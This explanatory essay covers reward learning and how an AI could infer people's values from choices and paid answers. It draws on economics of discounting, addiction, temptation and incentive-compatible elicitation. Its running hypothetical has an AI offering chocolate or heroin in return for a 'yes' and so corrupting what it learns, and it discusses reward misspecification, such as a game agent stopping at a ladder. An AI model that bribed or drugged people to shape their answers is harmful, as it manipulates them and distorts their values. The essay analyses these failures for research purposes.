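For example, suppose an exchange gives someone a reward of 9.1 today and takes away 10 tomorrow. If their discount factor is 0.91, the exchange is worth nothing to them, since 0.91 × 10 is 9.1. An AI that believes this is their discount factor can therefore add 10,000 copies of the exchange to their reward function without changing any of its predictions. If the true factor is 0.9, each copy is worth 0.1 to the person, and all of them together are worth 1,000, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

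The same paper proves that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to the largest possible error in the reward function. Part of the reason is that the error scale doesn't account for how strong a preference is. With β at 1, someone who prefers concerts to evenings at home by 0.002 goes to 50.05% of them, and someone with the opposite preference goes to 49.95%. An AI that confuses the two makes an error of 1, the maximum, even though the mistake harms the person very little.

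These are worst-case results that allow the reward function to take almost any form. If the AI could rule out functions that contain strange exchanges, it might tolerate a wrong discount factor, but its designers would have to be sure they had not excluded the person's true function. Offers can also avoid the problem if each payment arrives at the same time as the thing it is weighed against, as in the search for the value of a concert.

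### Setting aside suspect choices

Economists have a similar problem when people's choices depend on circumstances that shouldn't matter. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that does not require a model of how people go wrong. They separate the options from the conditions of the choice, such as the time of day or the order of the options. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If the person's choices conflict, the rule doesn't rank the two options.

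An observer can then set aside choices made under suspect conditions, which may resolve the conflict. Bernheim and Rangel wanted evidence from outside the choices, for instance from psychology or neuroscience, that the person had misunderstood their options or that their attention or memory had failed. One of their examples is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road and is hit by a car coming from the right. Stepping into the road doesn't show that the visitor wanted to be hit.

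Whether an answer given for a reward is suspect depends on why the person gave it. Suppose someone says "yes" to r when craving heroin and "no" to the same offer when not. The rule treats craving as a condition of the choice and does not rank the two answers, so the AI can't conclude that r is true. It could set aside the "yes" if it had evidence that craving distorts judgement. Bernheim and Rangel argued in a 2004 paper on addiction that much drug use by addicts is a mistake triggered by cues in their surroundings.

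The chocolate is different because the person gets to eat it, so it is part of the option they chose and not a condition under which they chose. Someone who understands the question and lies to get the chocolate has made no mistake, so there is no reason to discard their choice. The AI makes an error only if it treats the choice as evidence about concerts, and a rule for removing the person's mistakes doesn't prevent that.

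The rule also relies on a normative assumption about what counts as a failure of attention or judgement. The AI in *Heroin model* would not count the drugged person's request for more heroin as a failure, because its compound reward function makes the request rational. Evidence about the brain could change its conclusion only if it already assumed that some brain processes lead people away from what they value.

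### Whether there is a reward function to find

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the assumption that people have a single reward function. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. The paper cites experiments in which people's preferences have such gaps. A reward function can't represent a gap because it gives each outcome a number, so either one outcome scores higher or the two are equal. The paper also argues that having gaps doesn't make a person irrational.

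On this view, people often construct a preference when they need one, from reasons and values they may never have weighed against each other. Someone might find concerts beautiful but tiring and have no overall opinion until the AI asks whether they value live classical music. They would then weigh the beauty against the tiredness, perhaps with the chocolate in mind, and might answer "yes" on this occasion but "no" on another.

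The word "reward" also has several meanings, including what a person finds desirable in itself and a biological signal that helps the brain learn. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin used the biological sense to ask whether AI systems should promote what people's own learning processes treat as rewarding. He found some reason to think that this would help people lead good lives, but also considerable uncertainty. People could have a reward function in this sense, but it may differ from what they would say they value. For example, heroin might score highly on it even for someone who wishes they had never tried the drug.

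The best reply is that a reward function can be useful without describing a person exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions are compact and practical, and that learning them can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as deciding whether to spend forty dollars on a concert ticket. There the AI needs only a rough price, whether or not the person had that price in mind beforehand.

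Offers can even help reveal a gap. Suppose someone might accept or refuse any payment between 0.2 and 0.5 per concert. A single search would produce an exact-looking figure in this range, but another search might produce a different one. An AI that repeated the search could record the range. It would also have to distinguish the gap from random error. With random error, the chance of acceptance rises steadily with the payment, but within a gap it need not rise at all.

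This reply is much weaker for the question Armstrong's AI asks, where r is supposed to be the person's entire reward function, including how they would weigh things they have never compared. If they have no such function, "yes" is false for every r. An AI that considers only reward functions can't conclude that the person has none, so each "yes" it gets by offering a reward will only move its confidence from one wrong candidate to another.

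## How people weigh a reward now against later losses

Armstrong's argument about the paid question works only if the short-term reward is small compared with the loss from a false answer. In the concert example, whether this held depended on how patient the person was, and it still does if a "yes" commits them to a boring concert every evening forever. At −0.1 each, the concerts add up to −0.1 × γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99 per day, the total is −9.9, and chocolate worth 1 hardly matters. If γ is 0.9, the total is −0.9, so the chocolate outweighs all the concerts.

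As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the discounted total of a never-ending loss grows without limit. For a perfectly patient person, no brief pleasure, even from heroin, could make up for such a loss. For anyone less patient, an AI that knows a reward is short-term still has to find out how much the person cares about what comes afterwards.

### Impatience that depends on the delay

Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its weight with each extra day of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, its weight after a delay of t days is 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. If k is 1, the reward loses half its weight over the first day but only about 3% of its remaining weight between the thirtieth day and the thirty-first.

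In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. With a discount rate k of 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes the $100. $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person prefers the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

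Offering a reward for an answer can produce the same reversal. In the table, answering "yes" earns the chocolate immediately and leads to a hundred daily concerts, starting the next day. Each person decides either on the day or thirty days in advance, knowing what the AI will offer.

| How the person discounts | On the day: chocolate against concerts | Thirty days before: chocolate against concerts |
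|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, γ = 0.99 | 1 against 6.3: "no" | 0.74 against 4.6: "no" |
| Exponentially, γ = 0.9 | 1 against 0.9: "yes" | 0.042 against 0.038: "yes" |
| Hyperbolically, k = 1 | 1 against 0.42: "yes" | 0.032 against 0.14: "no" |

The impatient exponential discounter consistently thinks the chocolate is worth losing the concerts. The hyperbolic discounter's answer depends on when the AI asks. On the day, this person would accept the chocolate unless the concerts went on for about 92 years. The concerts can eventually outweigh the chocolate because the hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit.

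Economists often use a simpler formula called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson popularised in the 1990s. A reward today has a weight of 1, and a reward t days away has a weight of φγᵗ, where φ is a number below 1 that reduces everything later than today by the same proportion. If φ is 0.8 and γ is 0.999, $110 tomorrow is worth about $88 today, so the person takes $100 now. If both rewards are delayed by a month, φ applies to both and cancels out, so the person prefers the $110. The weight w in the paid question works much like φ.

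In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) cite a proof that only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals. They also show that a person's behaviour depends on how they deal with their changes of mind. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. With k at 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so they would rather go home.

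A resolute person joins a gym, exercises as planned and gets fit. A naive person joins expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead and wastes the membership fee. A sophisticated person foresees that they would skip the exercise, so they never join. The three behave differently even though they have the same reward function and the same discount rate k.

### The case for rational addiction

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) makes the strongest case that an addict's choices reveal the addict's real preferences. In their theory, an addict has stable preferences, discounts exponentially and foresees the consequences of each dose. Addictive goods differ from other goods in that past use makes the person worse off overall but increases the benefit of the next dose.

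For example, suppose an evening without heroin is worth 0 to someone who has never used it, and an evening with it is worth 3. For a habitual user, the figures are −10 and −4. A dose improves the habitual user's evening by 6 and the newcomer's by 3, although the habitual user is worse off either way. The theory can therefore explain intense craving without supposing that the user is confused or that heroin is good for them. It also explains why someone might start, because even if the habit lasts forever, the first evening's 3 outweighs all the later evenings at −4 for anyone whose γ is below about 0.43 per day.

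The theory can be tested. If addicts look ahead, smokers should cut down when they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, because smoking now would make next year's cigarettes harder to give up. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported evidence in 1994 that they do.

An AI that accepted this theory would judge whether the drug was good for the drugged person in *Heroin model* by what they did before they had the habit, not by their eagerness once drugged. If they knew what heroin does and avoided it, they thought the later losses outweighed the reward of the first dose.

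The theory is less helpful to an AI that offers heroin in exchange for answers. According to the theory, people who care least about the future are the most likely to be addicted. An AI that accepted this should therefore expect a heroin user to give little weight to later losses, and should not take their "yes" as a sign that they have considered the consequences.

The main difficulty for the theory is that many addicts try to restrict their own choices. Someone who flushes their supply at night and buys more in the morning has paid twice. A person with stable preferences and exponential discounting has no reason to do this, but a hyperbolic discounter who foresees wanting more in the morning does. The evidence about cigarette prices fits both, since a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter also looks ahead.

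One can regard addiction as a choice without accepting Becker and Murphy's account of it. Lewis (2011) discusses the view of Gene Heyman, who treats addiction as an ordinary choice in which immediate rewards appeal more than long-term gains. Lewis adds that craving peaks when the drug becomes available. If so, an AI that makes a drug available to someone to learn what they value makes their answer less reliable.

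### What opioid-dependent patients chose

*Impulsive and Self-Control Choices in Opiate-Dependent Patients and Non-Drug-Using Control Participants* (Madden, Petry and colleagues, 1997) compared patients with people of similar age, gender, education and IQ who did not use drugs. Participants chose between a hypothetical $1,000 after a delay and a smaller sum at once. For each of seven delays, from one week to 25 years, the researchers adjusted the smaller sum until the two options were equally attractive, much as the AI adjusted its offers to find the value of a concert. The patients then made similar choices between a smaller amount of heroin at once and $1,000 worth after a delay.

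The patients discounted money more steeply than the other group did, and they discounted heroin more steeply than money. Becker and Murphy would predict the first result. The second is hard to explain with a single discount factor. An AI that assumed one and measured someone's patience with money would overestimate their patience with heroin. Madden, Bickel and Jacobs later studied 18 heroin-dependent people in *Discounting of Delayed Rewards in Opioid-Dependent Outpatients* and found that a hyperbolic curve described their choices better than an exponential one.

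People dependent on opioids discount future rewards more steeply on average than controls do, but the difference is moderate. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* cites a pooled difference of 0.76 standard deviations between opiate-dependent people and controls. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen patient discounts more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 70% of the time. In *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine*, the average discount rate, k, was 0.084 for opioid-dependent people and 0.045 for healthy controls, and the spread within each group was about as large as its average. An AI could therefore infer little about someone's patience from their opioid dependence alone.

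These figures also show how impatient people must be for the argument about answers given for a reward to apply. If k is a daily rate, the hundred boring concerts would count as a loss of 2.6 to someone with the patients' average k and 3.7 to someone with the controls' average. Both would turn down chocolate worth 1. The corresponding values of w are about 0.26 and 0.37, well above the 0.05 in the earlier example where the AI was misled. But both are also well below 1, so an AI that assumed people give later losses their full weight would be wrong about the healthy controls too, and could mislead itself about them by offering any reward worth between 3.7 and 10.

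Craving may widen this range. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study by Gary Badger, George Loewenstein and colleagues of 13 heroin addicts who had stopped using heroin and were taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Over eight weeks, the patients made real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine. In some choices, the extra dose would come in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Patients valued this delayed dose at a median of $35 just after a regular dose and $60 just before one, when they were craving. When they were craving and could have the extra dose at once, they valued it at a median of $75.

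Patients valued a dose five days away at $35 when they had just had one and at $60 when they were waiting for one. The delay was the same, so a discount factor alone can't explain the difference. Craving added $25 to the value of the delayed dose, and bringing the dose forward by five days added another $15 while they were craving. The exact amounts are uncertain because there were so few patients. If an AI offers a dose for an answer, craving can make a false "yes" more likely both by increasing the value of the dose, b, and by reducing the weight on later losses, w.

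The researchers concluded that people who have just had a dose underestimate how badly they will want one later, which would make $60 a better-informed figure than the calm valuation of $35. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, these medians would not settle whether the extra dose is better or worse than a sum between $35 and $60, unless there were separate evidence that one of the two states distorts judgement.

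*Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review, describes another study that measured patience directly. Thirteen outpatients chose between immediate and delayed rewards two hours after a dose of buprenorphine and again five days after one, four times in each state. They discounted both money and heroin more steeply when the dose had worn off, at all three sizes of reward. These may be the same patients as in the Badger study, which had the same sample size and length and also involved the lead researcher, Giordano. Another thirteen people started the study but dropped out. The review found mixed results for deprivation in general.

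An AI might not get better answers by waiting until someone has recovered from addiction. *Neurocognitive Impulsivity in Opiate Users at Different Lengths of Abstinence* found that discounting was unrelated to how long former users had been abstinent. The study compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show whether any of them had become more patient or had been impatient before they first used opiates.

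### Inferring values from short-sighted choices

Evans and colleagues tried building present bias into the inference. Their program allows for people who discount hyperbolically, either naively or with foresight, and people who don't discount at all. It estimates the person's values, beliefs and impatience together. In one test, where a person ate at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the cafe. A program that allowed only for random errors inferred that they preferred donuts.

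The program infers what people value from the routes they take. Alice, one of the simulated people, sets off towards the cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set off towards it, but not so much more that she could resist the donuts when they were close. Human judges who had already seen her go to the cafe twice rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for this route. This suggests that people interpret one another as the program does, though it can't prove that either is right.

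A program that infers what people value can assign a high probability to the wrong answer if it leaves out present bias. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days of delay, a program that assumed rationality with random errors gave a probability close to 1 that finishing was worth less to the person than the effort. When the person did finish, the program attributed the whole episode to random error, and its estimate returned to roughly where it started. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring about finishing.

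Steinhardt and Evans also point out that companies tend to have short records of many people rather than long records of each. Such data make it hard to tell whether two people want different things or are at different stages of the same plan. An answer given for a reward is an extreme case, since the AI sees only one choice, made when the reward is most tempting. It doesn't see that a hyperbolic discounter would have refused the same offer a month earlier.

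But short-sightedness can help an AI learn what a person values if the AI models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers who differed in how much they valued speed and other things. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged into the next lane in much the same way, so their driving revealed almost nothing about their values. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and merged if they didn't.

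The researchers measured how well a program could infer which of four reward functions a driver had. With no information about the driver, the program would give each function a probability of 25%. The typical probability it gave the true function was still about 25% for far-sighted drivers, but about 50% for the most short-sighted ones.

The concert question works similarly. One person might find each concert slightly boring, at −0.1, and another very boring, at −0.3. If both have a discount factor of 0.99, a hundred concerts total −6.3 for the first and −18.8 for the second, so both refuse chocolate worth 1. If both have a factor of 0.9, the totals are −0.9 and −2.7, so only the first accepts. An AI that knew both were impatient could tell from this one offer who finds concerts more boring, but with patient people it would have to change the offer to find out.

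This advantage depends on how the program models people's irrationality. When Chan and colleagues' program treated systematically irrational people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It did much better when it assumed the right kind of irrationality, even if it got the degree wrong. All the people were simulated, because the researchers could not have known real people's true reward functions.

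Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion. If a person doesn't discount exponentially, an AI can't always determine what would be best for them by a more patient standard, even if it knows exactly how they discount and sees everything they would do in a given environment. The difficulty again comes from exchanges that are worth nothing to the person and so don't affect their choices. For example, if tomorrow counts half as much as today, gaining 5 today and losing 10 tomorrow is worth 0 to the person, but −5 by a standard that counts both days equally.

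The two papers are compatible because Chan and colleagues' driving program had only four candidates to choose from, while Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. Skalse and Abate's result also concerns a single environment, and an AI that can make offers has other options. It could wait until tomorrow and find out what the person would give up to avoid losing the 10. But it can't learn from offers whether to follow the patient standard at all. Skalse and Abate point out that when preferences change over time, there is no single answer to which behaviour is best, so someone has to decide whether the AI should serve the wishes the person had when joining the gym or their later wish to go home.

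An AI can also make the opposite mistake and overlook how far ahead someone is looking. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. In a common training method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and their choices are interpreted as if they considered only the rewards within each clip. If they also consider where each clip leads, the method attributes the value of the goal to the steps towards it.

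A small mistake of this kind can do a lot of harm. In the paper's example, an AI waits in a neutral state, then passes through an unpleasant state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal worth M, after which it has to wait again. If M is 20 and each wait lasts a hundred steps on average, repeating the cycle gives the person about 0.19 per step. If the AI wrongly believes that the unpleasant state has a reward of 1, it will stay there and the person will lose 1 at every step, which is the worst result any behaviour could give them.

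In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a program trained on human comparisons to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It climbed a ladder that players must use to reach a key, but stopped at the top. An AI would likewise mistake a means for an end if it offered a person chocolate for saying "yes" and concluded that they enjoyed saying it, when they said it only to get the chocolate.

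A program may predict someone's behaviour well even when it is wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that models them as enjoying boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

### Choices made before the offer

Beth, another of Evans and colleagues' simulated people, has much the same tastes as Alice but knows she would give in if she passed the donut shop, so she takes a longer route to the cafe. Her detour shows that she would rather not be tempted, and its length gives a lower limit on how much she cares about avoiding temptation. Buying a donut once outside the shop would show only that the temptation was strong enough.

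Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a theory around such choices in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). They consider how a person ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which they will choose later. In standard theory, a menu is worth as much as its best option, so adding an option never makes it worse. In theirs, the value of a menu M is

U(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the options in M. The function u gives what an option is worth without temptation, and v gives how tempting it is. The person eventually chooses the option with the highest u + v. The second term subtracts the temptation of the most tempting option, whether or not they choose it.

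Suppose r is false, a dose is worth 1 and the stake is 10, as in the earlier example. Saying "no" has a u of 0 and a v of 0. Saying "yes" for the dose has a u of 1 − 10, or −9. Its v is 4 for someone who finds the dose moderately tempting and 12 for someone who finds it overwhelming. The table gives the value of three menus to each of these people.

| Menu | Moderate temptation | Overwhelming temptation |
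|---|---|---|
| Only "no" | 0 | 0 |
| "No", or "yes" with the dose | −4: says "no" | −9: says "yes" |
| Only "yes" with the dose | −9 | −9 |

The first person resists, but loses 4 from the effort. The second gives in. Both would have been better off without the offer, and if they could decide in advance, the first would give up as much as 4 to prevent it and the second as much as 9. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter would also give something up to avoid an offer they expected to accept, but not one they expected to refuse, because in that model resisting takes no effort.

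If r is true, the offer gives the person a free dose for an answer they would have given anyway, so they have no reason to pay to prevent it. The second person's false "yes" sounds the same as a true one, but unlike someone for whom r is true, they would have paid the day before to prevent the offer. An AI could therefore let people choose in advance whether it asks the question with or without the dose.

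People do pay for this kind of restriction. In *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), Frank Schilbach describes a three-week field experiment with 229 low-income workers in India. He gave them a way to save money and randomly chose who would receive payments for being sober during the day, which he checked with breathalyser tests. The payments made people more sober, and their savings rose by about 60%. When he let participants choose between payments that depended on sobriety and payments that didn't, more than half were willing to give up money for the ones that did.

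The choices these workers made in advance show that many of them wanted to drink less, enough to pay for it. An observer who saw only how much they drank would conclude instead that they preferred drinking. The rise in savings also suggests that how much they valued the future depended partly on whether they were sober, although Schilbach attributed up to half of the rise to their having more money left after buying alcohol.

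A person's refusal to pay is much weaker evidence. Alice wouldn't pay to avoid the donut shop, because she doesn't expect to go in. Just after a dose, Badger's patients underestimated how strong their craving would be, so they would probably have paid too little to avoid a later temptation. Even a detour can have another explanation. In one version of Beth's walk that Evans and colleagues consider, a noodle shop on the longer route has closed, and Beth may have gone that way because she thought it was open.

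## When an answer about one's own reward is informative

An AI could ask someone whether they want to avoid a temptation, instead of watching whether they give something up to avoid it. But a rational person chooses an answer the way they choose any other action, by picking the one that leads to the best results under their own reward function. The AI can learn from the answer only if people with different reward functions have reasons to answer differently.

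### Answers that cost nothing

Economists call an answer cheap talk if it costs nothing to give, nobody can check it and it doesn't bind anyone. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a speaker knows something that a listener doesn't, and the listener's action affects both of them. The speaker says only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and these reports are more informative when the two want more similar things. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such reporting patterns exist, but confirmed the theorem.

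Suppose an AI decides what share of someone's evenings to fill with concerts. The best share by the AI's standard is t, which depends on the person's taste and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The AI also looks after the household budget, so the person would like slightly more concerts, a share of t + 0.05. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual share and the one they want.

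Exact answers don't work here. If the AI took them at face value, a person whose t is 0.40 would say 0.45. An AI that expected this would subtract 0.05, so the person would add 0.10, and so on. Rough answers do work. The most informative pattern in which neither side gains by changing has three answers:

| Answer | Given when t is | Share the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Rarely" | below 0.13 | 0.07 |
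| "Sometimes" | between 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Often" | above 0.47 | 0.73 |

A person whose t is 0.40 wants a share of 0.45. Answering "sometimes" gets them 0.15 too little and answering "often" gets them 0.28 too much, so they honestly answer "sometimes". If the person wanted a share at least 0.25 larger than the AI did, they would always be tempted to exaggerate, and the AI would learn nothing from any answer.

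If the AI shares the person's reward function, the gap is zero and the person can do no better than to report t exactly, provided the AI uses the answer. Even then, honest reporting isn't guaranteed. If the AI ignores answers, the person has no reason to choose one over another, and if the answers are arbitrary, the AI is right to ignore them.

Rewarding a "yes" gives the person and the AI different incentives even when they want the same share of concerts. Suppose the AI asks only whether the person wants concerts on more than half of their evenings. Without a reward for either answer, people whose preferred share t is above 0.5 say "yes" and get a share of 0.75, while the others say "no" and get 0.25. Now the AI offers chocolate worth 0.1 for a "yes", on a scale where the worst possible mistake about the share lowers the person's reward by 1. If the AI allows for the chocolate's effect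 on answers, everyone whose t is above 0.3 says "yes", and the AI chooses 0.65 for them and 0.15 for the rest. With chocolate worth 0.25, everyone says "yes". The AI interprets the answers correctly in both cases, but it learns less from a "yes" as the chocolate's value increases.

### Teaching by acts and by words

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot share a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a person who knows the robot is learning should teach it, even if that means acting less well. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If we count the robot's items as well as the person's, making two paperclips is worth 92θ, making two staples is worth 92(1 − θ), and making one of each is worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

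A robot that mistook this teaching for simply acting well would conclude that θ was exactly 0.5. It would still make the right items in this task, but the mistake could matter later. If the robot then had to make a thousand items of a single kind, it would have no reason to prefer paperclips to staples. But if θ were 0.55, the paperclips would be worth 550 to the person and the staples 450. Even a robot that knew it was being taught would have no better guess than 0.5, because a single choice among three options can't convey much.

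The person could tell the robot that θ is 0.52, make their two paperclips and still get fifty of each from the robot. This would avoid the 0.04 loss in reward from teaching by example, and the robot would know θ exactly. So asking adds to what the robot learns by watching, as long as the person knows θ and both sides want the same thing.

### Paying for an honest price

An AI can reward someone for answering without favouring either answer. If it gives chocolate for either "yes" or "no", the chocolate adds the same reward to both, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. This may persuade someone to answer, but it gives them no extra reason to be honest.

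The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, from *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), gives people a reason to answer truthfully, because their answer affects whether an exchange takes place but not the price, which is set by chance. Suppose someone holds a concert ticket worth $6 to them. The AI asks for the lowest price they would accept, then draws a price at random between $0 and $10. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, the AI buys the ticket at the drawn price. Otherwise the person keeps it.

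If a ticket is worth $6 to someone and they say $8, they lose whenever the drawn price is between $6 and $8. At $7, for example, they keep the ticket when they could have sold it for $7. If they say $4, they lose whenever the price is between $4 and $6. At $5, they sell the ticket for $1 less than it is worth to them. At any other price, either lie leads to the same result as the truth, so they can't gain by lying.

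For a stated price m, the average result is 6.80 − (m − 6)²/20:

| Stated price | Average result |
|---|---|
| $0 (always sells) | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6.60 |
| $6 | $6.80 |
| $8 | $6.60 |
| $10 (never sells) | $6.00 |

So one answer replaces the series of offers in the halving search, but the person has only a weak incentive to be exact. On average, an error of $1 costs them five cents, and an error of $2 costs them twenty cents.

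Experimenters can check the procedure by using an object whose value they set themselves. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) used an object worth $2, and only 16.7% of people stated $2. Cason and Plott attributed the errors to people misunderstanding the procedure, and concluded that choices do not always reveal preferences.

Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, gave 150 people in Potsdam a virtual object to sell, with prices drawn from 0 to 100 units. Half had an object worth 60 units to them and asked for 73 on average, while the rest had one worth 30 and asked for 54. Only 13% of the first group and 5% of the second named a price that was best for them. People who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to name such a price.

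Some participants may have thought that the seller receives the price they state. Someone who believed this should ask for 80 if the object is worth 60, and for 65 if it is worth 30. The most common request was 80 in the first group but 50 or 60 in the second, so this can't be the whole explanation. The stakes were also tiny, since a unit was worth one euro cent. By the same kind of calculation as for the ticket, the errors cost the average participant about two cents in the first group and four in the second. Poor results are not inevitable, as Späth cites a field experiment in which about 86% of bids were rational.

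Späth concludes that the method is suitable for comparing objects, because people asked for more when the object was worth more. The average requests were in the right order, but they differed by 19 units when the real values differed by 30. An AI that took the answers as rational would get both values wrong and underestimate the difference by more than a third.

The procedure also needs something the AI can trade, such as a ticket with a price, and the AI can't trade the truth of a claim about someone's entire reward function. It could instead ask how much the person would have to receive for the AI to act on a false r, but an honest price would include any impatience the person has when answering.

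### Questions that depend on earlier answers

An AI saves time if it chooses each question based on earlier answers, as in the search for the value of a concert. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, point out that a far-sighted person may then answer early questions falsely to get better offers later. They call a method "incentive compatible" if people do best, or very nearly best, by answering truthfully.

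In one example, an AI tries to find the sure sum that someone values as much as a lottery ticket. Suppose the true figure is $3 and the possible sums are the whole dollars from $1 to $7. The AI first offers a choice between $4 and the ticket, then offers less if the person takes the money and more if they take the ticket. After three questions, it picks one at random and gives the person what they chose, as is common in economic experiments.

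An honest person who values the ticket at $3 takes the $4, prefers the ticket to $2, and takes the $3, for an average value of $3.33. If they pretend that the ticket is worth $5, they turn down the $4, then take the $6 and the $5. These choices are worth an average of $4.67 to them, counting the ticket at $3, and the AI wrongly concludes that they value the ticket at $5. The AI would do even worse if it always honoured the last choice, because the person could steer the questions to $7 and take that.

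Asking in a fixed order doesn't help if the AI stops once the person accepts. Suppose it starts at $1 and raises the offer by a dollar at a time until the person accepts, then again honours one of the choices at random. A person who values the ticket at $3 and holds out until $7 has a one in seven chance of getting $7 and otherwise gets the ticket. That is worth $3.57 to them on average, while accepting at $3 would be worth $3. Anyone who values the ticket at less than $7, and each dollar equally, also gains by holding out, so the AI learns almost nothing about how much they value the ticket.

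Echenique and Prasad show that the AI can recover a person's true value for the ticket if the chance of receiving the accepted sum falls steeply enough as the sum rises, and the person gets the ticket whenever they don't receive the sum. Suppose each extra dollar cuts the chance to a third of what it was. Someone who values the ticket at $3 gains $1 if they hold out for $4 and receive it. Holding out for $5 would gain $2, but with only a third of the chance, so they stop at $4. Everyone who values the ticket at a whole number of dollars below $7 overstates that value by exactly $1, so the AI can subtract $1 to correct it. The same payment rule works with the halving search, so the AI can keep that search's speed.

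This remedy works better for a perfectly rational person than for a real one. If the chance is 1 at $1, it is only 1 in 729 at $7, so someone who values the ticket at $6 gains about a seventh of a cent from the overstatement that the AI relies on. A noisily rational person would barely notice the difference, so the AI would subtract a dollar from an answer that might contain any error.

Far-sighted people can also misrepresent their beliefs, which an AI needs to know to interpret their choices. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and an AI lets them choose between $1 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry. If they choose rain, the AI tests their confidence by offering $0.75 for rain or $1.50 for dry. If they choose dry, it offers $1.50 for rain or $0.75 for dry. The AI then picks one of their two choices at random and pays out on that one. Choosing rain both times is worth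 about $0.61 on average. Choosing dry first and then rain is worth about $0.68, because the false first answer doubles the second prize for rain.

For beliefs, the paper has a remedy that makes honesty close to the best policy. Each possible belief corresponds to a bet. The person repeatedly chooses between two of these bets, and the AI honours the last one chosen. The bets follow the spherical scoring rule, which makes the bet matching a person's actual belief worth the most to them. To someone who believes rain is 70% likely, the matching bet is worth about 0.76, the bet for 50% about 0.71 and the bet for 90% about 0.73. False answers steer the final choice towards bets that suit a different belief. The number of questions grows somewhat faster than the number of possible outcomes, but far more slowly than if the AI had to try every belief.

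In a series of questions, only people who look ahead mislead the AI, because someone who thinks only about the current question answers it honestly. When the AI instead offers a reward for saying "yes", a person who ignores the future gives a false answer to get it, and one who looks ahead refuses. An AI would therefore be wrong to discount a craving person's answers in a price search because their paid "yes" was unreliable, or to trust a patient person's answers there because they had turned down the chocolate.

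### One formula for acts and answers

An AI that receives both acts and answers needs some way to combine them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does or says as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. The probability of choosing option c from the set C is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β·E[r(ψ(c′))])

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The new element is ψ, the grounding function, which says what each option leads to. A sentence has no reward of its own, so the AI has to value it by its consequences. E stands for the average over those consequences if they are uncertain. The paper derives the formula for someone who settles for a result close enough to the best, with a lower β for someone who is less demanding.

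In one of the paper's examples, a person switches off a robot. They could either press the button, which stops the robot where it is, or do nothing, which lets it finish what it was about to do. When they press the button, the robot can conclude that they would rather it stop than finish, though they never said so.

The same formula covers the paid question about concerts, and the dispute about whether an answer is a report or an act becomes a dispute about ψ. If "yes" leads only to concerts, a "yes" from a perfectly rational person implies that the concerts are worth at least 0. If "yes" leads to chocolate worth 1 and then concerts, it implies only that the concerts are worth at least −1 in total.

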